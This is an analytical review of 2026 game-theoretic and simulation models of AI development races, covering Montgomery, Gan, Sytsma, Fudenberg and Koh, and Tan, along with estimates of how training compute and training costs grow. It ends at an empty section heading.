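If Germany succeeds in seven of ten runs, that result is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from 35 to 93 percent. A modeller can find out how many runs are enough by comparing batches of different sizes. *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models* (2019) compares batches of 1, 5, 50, 100 and 300 runs for a simulation of cells with DNA damage, and settles on 100.

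More runs would not test the two assumptions. Montgomery writes that Monte Carlo simulation allows a systematic study of different starting conditions and investment strategies, but all ten runs use the same starting values and rules, and only the monthly changes in q are random. To learn which assumptions matter, a modeller has to vary them and measure the effect, which is called sensitivity analysis. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, review more than 100 papers on investment under uncertainty. They note that a Monte Carlo simulation doesn't strictly qualify as global sensitivity analysis, in which all inputs vary together, unless its inputs and outputs are then analysed.

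One of the methods they describe would suit this model. The modeller varies the inputs at random, sorts the runs into successes and failures, and checks whether any input differs noticeably between the two groups. If the modeller varied the size of the cost from zero to 40 times its published value, this test would show that the size of the cost had no influence on who reached one billion.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, an American research organisation, presents a more recent and more fully tested simulation of competition between two economic blocs. Sytsma gives a range for each uncertain parameter, explains where the range comes from and says which ones are largely speculative. The simulation draws new values from these ranges across 4,000 runs. Sytsma also raised and lowered the key parameters of several illustrative scenarios by 20 percent. The type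 of outcome stayed the same in at least 80 of 81 runs for each scenario.

### What would make the two assumptions matter

Replacing e^(1 − q) with 1 − e^(−q) in the return formula would produce the diminishing returns that Montgomery describes. The return per unit of p would then rise from 3,935 at q = 0.5 to 6,321 at q = 1, 7,769 at q = 1.5 and 8,647 at q = 2.

Progress could also become harder as p rises. Suppose monthly growth were 12 percent multiplied by p^(−0.1). Growth would fall from 12 percent at a p of 1 to about 3.4 percent at the level needed to dominate. A country would then need more than 200 months to reach that level, compared with about 110 at a steady 12 percent, so no country would dominate within the ten years. Followers would also have an advantage, because a country with half the leader's p would grow at about 1.07 times the leader's rate.

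Costs would matter only if they were larger and countries took them into account. With the revised return formula and the published cost, a country that cared only about this month's profit would choose a q of 3.45, above the code's limit of 2. The cost would have to be more than 18 times higher for the best choice to fall below that limit. The modeller would also need separate evidence for each assumption to avoid double counting.

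The preprint has no such evidence. It cites no data on training compute, gives no source for its starting values and doesn't define what a p of 1 or a q of 0.6 would correspond to in a real country. Montgomery suggests more detailed national data on AI capabilities and investment for future research.

Although the title calls the model game-theoretic, no country in it chooses between options. An older model shows what changes when the players do. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, has two firms compete to make a discovery first. A firm's chance of success at any moment depends on its current effort and on the knowledge it has built up. The contribution of knowledge is γ · z^ψ, where z is the firm's stock of knowledge and γ measures how useful it is. Returns to knowledge diminish when ψ is below one. Effort u costs u^η/η, and the cost rises more than proportionally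 because η is above one. The firm's best choice is

u = (gain from one more unit of effort)^(1/(η − 1))

The gain combines a better chance of winning immediately with a larger stock of knowledge for later. If this gain doubles, effort also doubles when η is 2 but rises by only 41 percent when η is 3. A steeper cost curve therefore makes firms respond less to the prize, an effect that Montgomery's model cannot produce.

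Returns to knowledge also affect which firm invests more. Doraszelski finds that a firm tends to reduce its effort as its knowledge grows, because its past work already gives it a good chance of success. The follower eventually invests more than the leader, the reverse of the usual result in races with several stages. Early in the race, the follower may invest less than the leader, but only if returns to knowledge are increasing.

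## How do the AI race models of 2026 treat returns and compute?

*Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), an early formal model of the AI race, assumes neither diminishing returns nor exponentially rising costs. Fudenberg and Koh describe it as a static race in which developers choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. Each developer starts with a given capability and cannot buy more, so the model has no production function or cost curve. The 2026 models let technology advance over time, and most include compute or a development cost.

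### Research compute in a race between laboratories

Gan models laboratories that race through a "takeoff period". It starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) · (xK)^ε

K is a laboratory's total compute, x is the share used for capability research, and φ(F) is the productivity of research at capability F. The exponent ε is the elasticity, which Gan sets to one half.

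Two other forces speed up progress. Compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratory does, and research productivity, φ, rises tenfold during the takeoff period because better models help with research. A laboratory that puts half its compute into research finishes in 18 months but is only halfway up the capability scale after 15. By the end, it advances 28 times as fast as at the start, with a factor of 2.8 from growing compute and a factor of 10 from more productive research.

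### What a slower laboratory loses

To find the arrival date, Gan divides both sides of the equation by φ(F) and adds up each side over the whole takeoff period. The left side becomes a fixed amount of research that every laboratory has to complete. The right side is the amount that a laboratory with share x completes by date T:

(xK₀)^ε · (e^(γT) − 1) / γ

K₀ is the laboratory's compute at the start, and γ is ε times the growth rate of compute. A laboratory with share x has to complete the same amount of research as one that has a share of x₀ and arrives at T₀. Setting the two amounts equal gives

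e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε · (e^(γT₀) − 1)

When ε is one half, e^(γT) doubles every 12 months. It reaches 2.83 after 18 months, so the last bracket is 1.83. Cutting research from 50 to 25 percent of compute multiplies the bracket by the square root of two, to 2.59. The laboratory therefore arrives when e^(γT) reaches 3.59, after 22.1 months, so halving its research compute delays it by only about four months.

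The function φ no longer appears. Once the modeller fixes the 18-month reference period, AI's help with research affects when progress happens within that period, but not how much time a slower laboratory loses.

The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities and a deeper cut, always with an 18-month arrival at a 50 percent share. Only the 22.1-month figure is Gan's. The last column shows what would happen if compute didn't grow.

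| Elasticity ε | Arrival with 25% research (months) | Arrival with 5% research (months) | Arrival with 25% research and constant compute (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20.6 | 27.5 | 21.4 |
| 0.5 | 22.1 | 33.1 | 25.5 |
| 1 | 23.4 | 36.9 | 36.0 |

Slowing down delays a laboratory less when returns diminish more strongly. If a laboratory halves its research, it arrives 5.4 months later when returns are constant (ε = 1) but only 2.6 months later when ε is 0.25. Growth in compute also shortens the delay, because a slower laboratory does more of its research later, when it has more chips. This effect is large when returns are constant and small when they diminish strongly.

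The same numbers affect each laboratory's chance of winning the prize, because in Gan's contest a month's head start raises a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 8 percent. If one of three laboratories alone halves its research, its chance of winning falls from 33 to 27 percent. In the same contest, it would fall to 29 percent if ε were 0.25 and to 25 percent if ε were 1.

Diminishing returns also make faster research less efficient. At ε = 0.5, the laboratory that takes 22.1 months uses about 15 percent less research compute in total than the one that takes 18. If returns were constant, both would use the same amount.

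### Which inputs are assumptions

Gan assumes an 18-month race, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. The scenario also has three leading companies and a probability of catastrophe of 75 percent at full speed and 40 percent under a stricter safety regime. Gan calls these numbers illustrative and also tries a catastrophe probability of 25 percent.

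The elasticity of one half, the tenfold rise in research productivity and the six-month doubling of compute are assumptions. So are the 50 percent research share, the size of the prize relative to the rest of a company's value, and the discount rate of 0.25 percent a month.

Gan then fits four numbers to these inputs. Gan sets the scale of research productivity so that the takeoff period lasts 18 months, the scale of the danger to match the 75 percent, the rate of safety learning to match the 40 percent, and the decisiveness of the contest to match the 50 percent research share. The finding that three racing laboratories finish in 18 months therefore restates the inputs. The informative results come from changing something in the model, such as the number of laboratories or the rules they follow.

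### Compute without a price

Laboratories in this model don't pay for compute. They also lose nothing when they take it away from customers, because customer revenue during the takeoff period doesn't enter their payoff. The only reason to hold back is the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every laboratory's prize. Delay lowers this risk by leaving more time for safety research.

| Rule | Research share | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
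|---|---|---|---|
| Each laboratory chooses its own share | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The same, but arriving early doesn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common share that maximises joint value | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The result for the common share depends heavily on compute being free. Total compute grows about 2,900-fold over 69 months. A laboratory that follows the rule takes until about month 58 to reach the research compute that a racing laboratory starts with, and after four years it has covered only about 13 percent of the capability scale. Spending on chips would have to keep growing exponentially while the models improved slowly. A developer that had to fund this spending with income from better models might not be able to afford the rule.

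Gan finds that removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common share, or 89 percent if compute doubles every 20 months instead of every six. The order in which the modeller makes corrections matters much more. A racing laboratory also counts only a third of the danger its own research adds, and if the modeller corrects that first, removing the contest closes only 39 percent of the gap.

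Entry is also free in Gan's model, and each added laboratory brings its own full stock of compute. In a 2026 model that Gan cites, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, laboratories instead draw on a fixed pool of industry resources. In Gan's model, two laboratories put 11 percent of their compute into research and take 27.7 months, while four or five put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and take 14.6 months. Because entry is free, the model cannot show whether high costs would keep the fourth laboratory out.

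In this model, equal gains in capability take less research compute as capability rises, even though returns to research compute diminish. At full speed, the last hundredth of the capability scale takes about 28 percent as much research compute as the first, because the tenfold gain in research productivity outweighs the waste from using more compute at once. If the compute required rose exponentially along the same scale, later gains would take more than earlier ones.

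Safety research also has diminishing returns in the model, since quadrupling its share of compute makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. But unlike capability research, it doesn't speed up when total compute grows, which Gan acknowledges as a limit of the model. Safety progress therefore depends mainly on time, so delay is more valuable than it would be if growth in compute also sped up safety research.

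### Gaps between two economic blocs

Sytsma's RAND model asks whether an early lead in AI fades or grows. It follows the gaps between a leading and a following bloc in technology quality (x), in how widely they deploy AI (z) and in hardware capacity (h). Each gap is a logarithm, so a gap of 0.1 means that the leader is about 10 percent ahead. After the initial head start has faded, and while hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year by

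change in x = λx · x + β · z

change in z = λz · z + ρ · x

change in h = λh · h + μ · (income gap)

A negative λ means the gap closes by itself, for example because the follower imitates the leader. A positive λx means better AI speeds up the leader's research enough to widen the gap. The other terms connect the gaps. Deployment produces experience that improves the technology (β), better technology leads to more deployment (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ).

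If both λx and λz are negative, a lead still grows when

βρ > λx · λz

The left side is the strength of the loop from technology to deployment and back, and the right side is the strength of catching up. For example, if λx and λz are both −0.14, each gap alone would halve in about five years. Their product is 0.0196, so if β and ρ are equal, the lead grows when both exceed 0.14.

Suppose the leader starts 0.1 ahead in both technology and deployment, and capital adjusts quickly, so that the income gap is the sum of these two gaps. The leader's income is initially 22 percent higher than the follower's. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the two gaps shrink by 4 percent a year, and the income advantage falls to 9 percent after 20 years. If β and ρ are both 0.2, the gaps grow by 6 percent a year, and the advantage reaches 94 percent over the same period.

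The condition changes when a bloc lacks the chips or power to deploy AI as widely as it wants. Learning then depends on the hardware gap, and the lead grows if βμ > λx(λh + μ). With λx and λh both at −0.14 and μ at 0.05, β must exceed about 0.25. If μ is 0.1, a β of 0.06 is enough, but if μ is 0.01, no β in Sytsma's range is large enough. A hardware shortage can therefore protect the leader if the leader puts its extra income into hardware quickly enough.

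### Where returns and costs appear in Sytsma's model

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour in every task, which removes the diminishing returns that would come from adding AI to a fixed number of workers. Output still rises less than proportionally while the capital stock is fixed. With capital's share of income at 0.3, doubling effective labour raises output by 62 percent, and output doubles once capital has caught up. In an appendix, Sytsma drops the assumption of perfect replacement and finds that leads can still grow, although deploying more AI adds less while human work still matters.

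The model has no price for compute and no cost curve for technology. Income widens the hardware gap at the rate μ. The range of μ is meant to cover annual spending on AI infrastructure of 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP. If each step forward cost more than the last, the same income would buy less progress as the leader advanced, and β and μ would fall. Sytsma holds both constant and notes that β might instead rise, because more sophisticated systems could generate more valuable data.

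| Parameter | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| λx | Technology gap closes (negative) or widens (positive) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | Hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning from deployment | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Deployment from better technology | 0 to 1 |
| μ | Hardware from higher income | 0.003 to 0.1 |

Sytsma bases the ranges for λz and λh on the spread of smartphones and on construction times for chip factories and data centres. The ranges for β and ρ have no empirical basis.

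### The results follow largely from one range

About 21 percent of the 4,000 runs had conditions under which the gaps eventually close. In about 51 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The remaining 28 percent diverged slowly, with the leader ending up only about 30 percent richer on average. Extreme outcomes were most common (62 percent) when the head start lasted two years and capital adjusted quickly, and least common (39 percent) when it lasted three months and capital adjusted slowly.

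The range chosen for λx largely determines these shares, so they are not probabilities for the real world. The simulation draws λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 percent of the draws are positive, and a positive λx always makes the lead grow in this model.

Sytsma calculates the upper end of that range by assuming that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for technology quality, and that a quarter of the speed-up lasts as a gap after rivals have imitated it. This gives 0.53, which Sytsma rounds to 0.5. If only 5 percent of the speed-up lasted, the upper end would be about 0.1, and only about a quarter of the draws would be positive.

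Of the 2,024 runs with a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. Another 80 came from reinvestment in hardware, and only two came from the loop between technology and deployment alone. Well over 80 percent of the draws with a negative λx satisfy the condition βρ > λx · λz. But as deployment grows, it soon runs short of hardware, and the other condition then applies instead.

Sytsma also warns that the equations are linear. A follower closes the same fraction of the gap each year however far behind it is, although a large gap might give it more to copy. If catching up became faster as the gap grew, fewer combinations of parameters would produce divergence, and a lead that grows without limit in the linear model would settle at a large but finite size. In the example with β and ρ at 0.2, if the rate of catching up started at 14 percent a year and rose by 6 percentage points for each unit of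 gap, both gaps would settle at 1 and the leader's income would end up about 7.4 times the follower's.

### A fixed development cost in an arms-control game

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same capability equation to study an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. The follower starts six months behind and progresses through its own research and by absorbing the leader's methods. Absorption is free, closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month, and at first supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress.

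At that rate, absorption alone would halve the gap in about six and a half months. In Sytsma's model, halving the gap takes more than two years even at the fastest rate of technological catch-up. One model covers the most advanced AI and the other covers a whole economy's technology, but in both, the follower catches up at no cost.

In Gan's game, diminishing returns let the leader defend its lead with little compute. At the same capability and date, the follower's own research advances at 13 percent of the leader's full speed. Because research speed grows with the square root of compute, the leader can match the follower's speed with less than 2 percent of the compute it uses for research at full speed, or 0.86 percent of all its compute. With constant returns and the same relative speed, the leader would need about 6.6 percent of all its compute.

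The game includes the cost of development only as a lump sum. In the same units as the prize, the cost is 0.8 for a country that develops AI and 0.2 for one that pauses. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, of which 0.9 comes from lower risk and 0.6 from the saved cost. In the baseline, an agreement works only while a country has at least 6.9 months to respond to a secret advance. As compute grows, the time the follower needs to catch up with a paused leader falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 5.7 months after two years. The agreement therefore stops working after 18.9 months.

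The lump sum stays the same even though compute grows 16-fold in those two years. According to Gan's formulas, raising the cost of development from 0.8 to 1.0 would cut the necessary response time to about 4.1 months, so the agreement would last beyond month 24. But at 1.2, a country that caught its rival cheating would no longer gain by restarting its own programme, so the threat of a restart would no longer hold the agreement together.

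### Free development and a single payment

Fudenberg and Koh leave development costs out of *Racing to Ruin*. Each firm advances at a constant speed until it stops for good, so it cannot spend more to go faster. Diminishing returns appear only in profits. When firms can see each other stop, the race never goes past the point where one more step would raise a tied firm's profit by a smaller percentage than the risk of disaster it adds.

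Whether such a point exists depends on how profits grow. In one example, the prize grows exponentially with technology, so each step raises profit by the same percentage. If the risk per step is also constant, there is either no race at all or a race with no upper limit. In another example, firms use better technology to lower their production costs, and each step helps less than the last because there is less cost left to remove. With one set of values, the leading firm stops after cutting its costs by 40 to 44 percent, even though the risk per step never rises. Stopping saves no money in the published model, so adding a running cost of development would give firms another reason to stop early.

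Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, includes a single payment, I, which a country makes when it deploys artificial general intelligence. The value of the technology, V, changes at random over time and doesn't depend on spending. Returns do diminish in safety research, where each extra month adds less to the probability π that the system is safe. If the winner takes everything, a country deploys as soon as V reaches

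I / π

A catastrophe would do the same damage to both countries whichever of them caused it, so the damage cancels out of each country's decision to deploy. For example, if I is 10, π is one half and the damage to each country is 100, a country deploys when V reaches 20. However, it would break even only when V reached 120, and the two countries together would benefit only if V exceeded 220. Doubling the payment would delay deployment until V reached 40.

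The payment has this effect only because the country that deploys first pays it and the other does not. In practice, a developer pays for research and training before it can deploy. If both countries had already paid for development, that cost would cancel out, as the damage does, and the threshold would fall to zero. Tan's result therefore applies to deployment costs and has little bearing on rising development costs.

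### The models compared

| Model | Returns | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | None, because capability is fixed | None | Developers trade safety for speed |
| Gan, race between laboratories | Pace grows with the square root of research compute; research productivity rises tenfold | None; compute doubles every six months | 18 months when racing (an input), 69 under a common rule |
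| Sytsma | Linear effects between gaps; no diminishing returns to AI labour once capital adjusts | No price for compute; income widens the hardware gap | 21% of runs converge; 51% reach a 100-fold income gap |
| Gan, agreement between countries | As in the race between laboratories, plus free absorption of the leader's methods | Lump sum of 0.8 for developing or 0.2 for pausing | An agreement can hold for 18.9 months |
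| Fudenberg and Koh | Constant speed; returns can diminish in profits | None | The race has a limit if profits level off or risk rises, and firms see each other stop |
| Tan | Value doesn't depend on spending; returns to safety research diminish | One payment at deployment | Countries deploy before they would break even |

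## Do trends in training compute and cost justify an exponential cost curve?

Laboratories in Gan's race model get compute for free, but real developers pay for it. Researchers estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs and its cost have both grown exponentially for years. This growth doesn't by itself justify an exponential cost curve, because developers with constant returns could have spent the same amounts.

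### Growth in training compute

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated the training compute of notable machine learning models. Epoch AI puts the growth it found in 2022 at about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2022, and later recommended a figure of four- to fivefold for recent years. Its newer estimate is that compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because of higher spending and partly because of better hardware.

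For frontier language models, Epoch AI tracks those that were among the five largest by compute. It estimates that their training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. That range makes a large difference once growth compounds. Over five years, fourfold growth multiplies compute by about 1,000 and sixfold growth by about 7,800.

The estimate also fits 2026 less well than earlier years. Epoch AI puts the total increase since 2020 at about 10,000-fold. At fivefold a year, that increase would take 5.7 years and be complete by autumn 2025. Developers of closed models now disclose little, and in September 2026 the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, was still that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025.

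### Putting a price on a training run

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) selected 41 models from a database of 796 notable models. Each came out between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and ranked among the ten largest by compute at release.

Their preferred method charges a training run only for the value its chips lose while it lasts, plus electricity. They assume that a chip loses 28 percent of its value each year as better chips appear. The hardware cost is then roughly

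value of each chip at the start × chip-years of training × 0.32

where 0.32 is the continuous rate equivalent to a 28 percent annual loss. For example, suppose a developer trains a model for 95 days on chips that have been on the market for two years. The chips have already fallen to 52 percent of their purchase price, and the run uses up another 4.4 percent of it. For hardware that cost $800 million, that is about $35 million. These numbers are close to those for OpenAI's GPT-4, for which Cottier and colleagues estimate $800 million of hardware and a training cost of $40 million, including electricity.

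They also priced each run at cloud rental rates and estimated what the hardware cost to buy.

| Cost measure | Growth per year | 90% interval | Estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware depreciation and electricity | 2.4× | 2.0–2.9 | 41 |
| The same, without models trained on Google's own chips | 3.0× | 2.4–3.7 | 22 |
| Cloud rental | 2.5× | 2.1–3.1 | 36 |
| Hardware purchase | 2.5× | 2.1–3.0 | 40 |

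The three ways of measuring cost give similar growth rates but different amounts. Compared with depreciation, rental prices give costs about twice as high, and hardware purchase prices give costs 10 to 100 times as high. A race model therefore has to specify which measure it uses. Depreciation suits a developer that can use its chips for something else afterwards. The purchase price is a better measure of what a newcomer without a cloud provider would have to raise.

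Costs also vary a lot around the trend. A model's release date accounts for only 58 percent of the variation in the logarithm of its cost.

### The rates in 2026

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that training compute was growing by a factor of 5 a year, training cost by 3.5 and chip performance per dollar by 1.49. These figures are consistent with each other. Cost is compute divided by compute per dollar, so it should grow by a factor of 5/1.49, or about 3.4, a year. The chip figure is in constant 2025 dollars, and 3 percent annual inflation would raise the result to about 3.5.

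However, Epoch AI does not explain how it got the 3.5. If it used this same division, the agreement is not independent evidence. Comparing two models gives a rough check. Grok 4 came out 2.3 years after GPT-4, used about 24 times the compute and cost about 12 times as much. Compute therefore grew by a factor of 3.9 a year and cost by a factor of 2.9, so the price of a calculation fell by a factor of 1.3 a year.

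This puts yearly growth in the record cost between the factor of 3.5 and Cottier and colleagues' 2.4. Their data go back further and include image and game-playing systems, while Epoch AI's fivefold figure covers only language models since 2020. The choice of rate matters for any projection because in five years, a cost that multiplies by 2.4 each year rises 80-fold, while one that multiplies by 3.5 rises 525-fold.

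### The billion-dollar forecast

Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4's $40 million cost in March 2023 and multiplied it by 2.4 for each year after that. The forecast was imprecise, since the ends of their 90 percent interval for the growth rate would give about $560 million and $2.3 billion.

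The newest detailed estimate of the cost of a single training run is Epoch AI's $490 million for Grok 4. The group estimates that xAI used 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 AI chips, and multiplies that by a rental price of about $2 an hour. A second calculation, based on depreciation and electricity, gives the same total. But their agreement doesn't reduce the largest uncertainty, the number of chip-hours, because both calculations use the same estimate, which depends on vague public statements by xAI.

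Grok 4 cost more to train than the forecast implied. Growth from GPT-4's cost by a factor of 2.4 a year would have reached only about $305 million by July 2025. If the record training cost had kept growing from Grok 4's level, it would have passed $1 billion in about May 2026 at the same rate, or about February 2026 at a factor of 3.5 a year.

The forecast is plausible, but no published estimate confirms it. In December 2026, Epoch AI's table of training costs still had no entry later or more expensive than Grok 4. Developers could afford a run at the forecast cost, however. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If half of that went to research and development, and a tenth of that half to final training runs, Anthropic would be spending about $2 billion a year on final runs.

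In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more aggressive forecast, that a training run would cost close to $1 billion that year. This looks premature. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Middle values give a cost of roughly $390 million. The run would have cost more than $1 billion only if all three figures were near the top of their ranges.

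### The final run and the rest of development

All of these figures except Anthropic's total spending cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Developers also pay for experiments, failed attempts and staff. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run. For GPT-4, they put the cost of hardware for the whole of development at $90 million, and the cost of hardware and electricity for the final run at $40 million. Research staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the total cost of the four models they studied in detail.

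A company's research budget is larger still. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclose their spending on research compute in stock market filings. Final runs took 9.6 percent of this spending at OpenAI, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai. OpenAI's research budget was $5 billion, while the other two each spent between $140 million and $220 million, so the share is low at smaller developers too. Experiments often leave chips idle, though, so final runs probably account for a larger share of calculations than of spending.

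These shares imply that research compute costs 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs, well above most of Cottier and colleagues' range. Cottier and colleagues count work towards one model, while Denain and Wu count all of a company's spending on research compute, including basic research and models it never releases.

Counting only final training runs makes a cost curve too low, and it also distorts the curve's shape if their share of compute spending changes, which can happen quickly. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, which on its own would suggest that OpenAI's costs had fallen. But Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

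### The same spending from two technologies

Even perfect data on total spending would not show the shape of the cost curve, because spending also depends on the size of the prize. In the contest solved earlier, two equal players each spend s · V/4, where V is the prize and s combines returns, costs and the decisiveness of the contest. If s stays the same and the prize grows 3.5-fold a year, spending also grows 3.5-fold a year, whatever the technology.

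The table compares two technologies, both with s equal to 1. Under constant returns, each $1 billion buys one unit of capability, and a player's chance of winning is its share of total capability. Under exponential costs, each unit of capability costs ten times as much as the one before, and level 3 costs $1 billion. A lead of one unit then gives 10-to-1 odds of winning.

| Year | Prize ($ billion) | Spending by each player ($ billion) | Capability, constant returns | Capability, exponential costs |
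|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 14 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.54 |
| 2 | 49 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 4.09 |
| 3 | 172 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 4.63 |

The players spend the same amounts in both cases, and only the capability columns differ. Those columns are hard to compare with data because capability has no natural unit and methods improve from year to year. Epoch AI's capability index has risen in a nearly straight line since late 2024, much like the last column, but that could also reflect how the index is built.

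If the prize in this contest stayed at $4 billion, each player would keep spending $1 billion a year under either technology, so an exponential cost curve doesn't cause spending to grow exponentially. Sustained growth in spending instead suggests that developers expect to gain more from winning, or that they always wanted to spend more and can now raise the money.

If a step is defined as whatever progress a year brings, the cost per step will rise exponentially whenever spending does, even under constant returns. So the 3.5-fold increase in cost from one year's best model to the next does not show that equal improvements become exponentially more expensive. Cottier and colleagues do write that better AI requires exponentially more compute, but they cite separate economic research and experiments on model size for this, not their own cost trend.

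### Evidence that could tell them apart

Comparing developers with different budgets at the same date holds technology roughly constant. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025 range from 1.74 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI to 615,000 at SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. All else equal, OpenAI's 2.8-fold advantage would give it 2.8 times the capability under constant returns, but a lead of less than half a unit under the exponential curve in the table.

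Such a comparison is weak because these totals include the chips that serve customers, some of the estimates have wide and overlapping ranges, and developers differ in more than their budgets. The costs of individual runs are also hard to compare, because a dollar buys some developers more compute than others. Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra with more than twice the compute of GPT-4, but by Epoch AI's estimates it spent $30 million, compared with OpenAI's $40 million, partly because Google makes its own chips.

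The choice of models can also bias the result. When developers disclose little, Epoch AI uses high benchmark scores to find models that may have used a lot of compute. This is sensible for building a database, but it can miss models that used a lot of compute and scored badly. Such a sample would make compute look more productive than it is. A better test would compare one developer's small and large models, trained at the same time with the same methods.

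Another approach is to track the cost of reaching a fixed capability over time. Suppose the best model costs $100 million to train this year and next year's costs $350 million. If better methods and chips make this year's capability 4.5 times cheaper to reach by then, it will cost about $22 million. Next year, training a model at the new level will therefore cost almost 16 times as much as training one at the old level, although the cost of training the best model will have risen only 3.5-fold.

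The figure of 4.5 is Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic improvement, threefold a year, multiplied by the 1.49-fold gain in chips. The estimate for algorithms ranges from two to six, so the step could multiply the cost by about 10 to 31. Two prices also can't distinguish an exponential curve from a quadratic one. That would take the training costs of several older capability levels at the same date, with capability measured on a stated index. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that a given level of benchmark performance has become about 13 times cheaper each year since 2023, but this is the cost of using models rather than training them.

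### What could slow the trend

The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the computing power used for a training run grows fivefold a year, its share of new supply therefore doubles every year. Part of the fivefold growth comes from longer runs. Epoch AI estimates that training time has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which would mean that the computing power in use at any moment grows about 3.6-fold a year. The share of chips used by one run would then grow about 1.4-fold a year instead of doubling.

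A frontier training run still uses a small share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the AI chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to around 16 million H100s. Together, they could have provided the chip-hours used to train Grok 4 in about 15 hours. OpenAI's chips alone could have done so in six days.

A developer also needs chips for customers and experiments, so it will not use them all for one training run. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run of 10^27 FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's, would need at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the time, and he thought it would be irresponsible to use around half of them on one run for three months. By the end of 2025, 200,000 chips would have been only about 11 percent of OpenAI's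 capacity.

Developers' total compute can't grow faster than the world's supply forever. OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's supply of AI compute tripled in 2025. In an example from Epoch AI, two leading laboratories start with 20 percent of the world's supply and both trends continue. The laboratories would use about 80 percent within five years, and their growth would then have to slow to the world's pace.

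The size of the largest data centres is less of a constraint for now. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. Together with longer training runs, this allows training compute to grow about 4.6-fold a year. The largest known site has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100 chips. Nine months of training there would provide 40 times as many chip-hours as Grok 4 used and cost about $20 billion at $2 per chip-hour. If training compute grew fivefold a year, the largest run would not reach that size until about October 2027.

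Training runs can't keep getting longer, however, because a developer that starts early commits to older methods and chips. Suppose methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate g, and a run has to finish by a certain date. A run of length t then has an effective size proportional to

t · e^(−gt)

A training run that finishes on a given date has more time to calculate if it is longer, but it must start earlier, with worse technology. Its effective size is largest when its length in years, t, equals 1/g, where g is the continuous annual rate at which methods and chips together improve. If methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, g is about 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's median estimate, which has a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. Epoch AI expects runs to reach the limit around May 2027, though it could be as early as 2025 or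 as late as 2029. If the number of chips per run kept growing as before, compute would then grow 3.6 times a year instead of 5, and cost would grow 2.5 times a year instead of 3.5.

Money could also become a limit. The large cloud companies have increased their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. Since chips also deliver 49 percent more computing power per dollar each year, computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the same rate as chip sales. Epoch AI expects total capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. If the leading laboratories used most of the world's compute and still wanted fourfold annual growth, this spending would have to rise about 2.7-fold every year. However, an August 2026 study of Anthropic in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

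Scarce chips could also make the cost curve steeper. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers demand from Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. If doubling a developer's purchases raised the price it pays by 30 percent, twice the compute would cost 2.6 times as much, even if the technology had constant returns. That corresponds to a cost exponent k of about 1.4, which is steeper than linear but far from exponential.

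## Does each increase in compute buy less capability?

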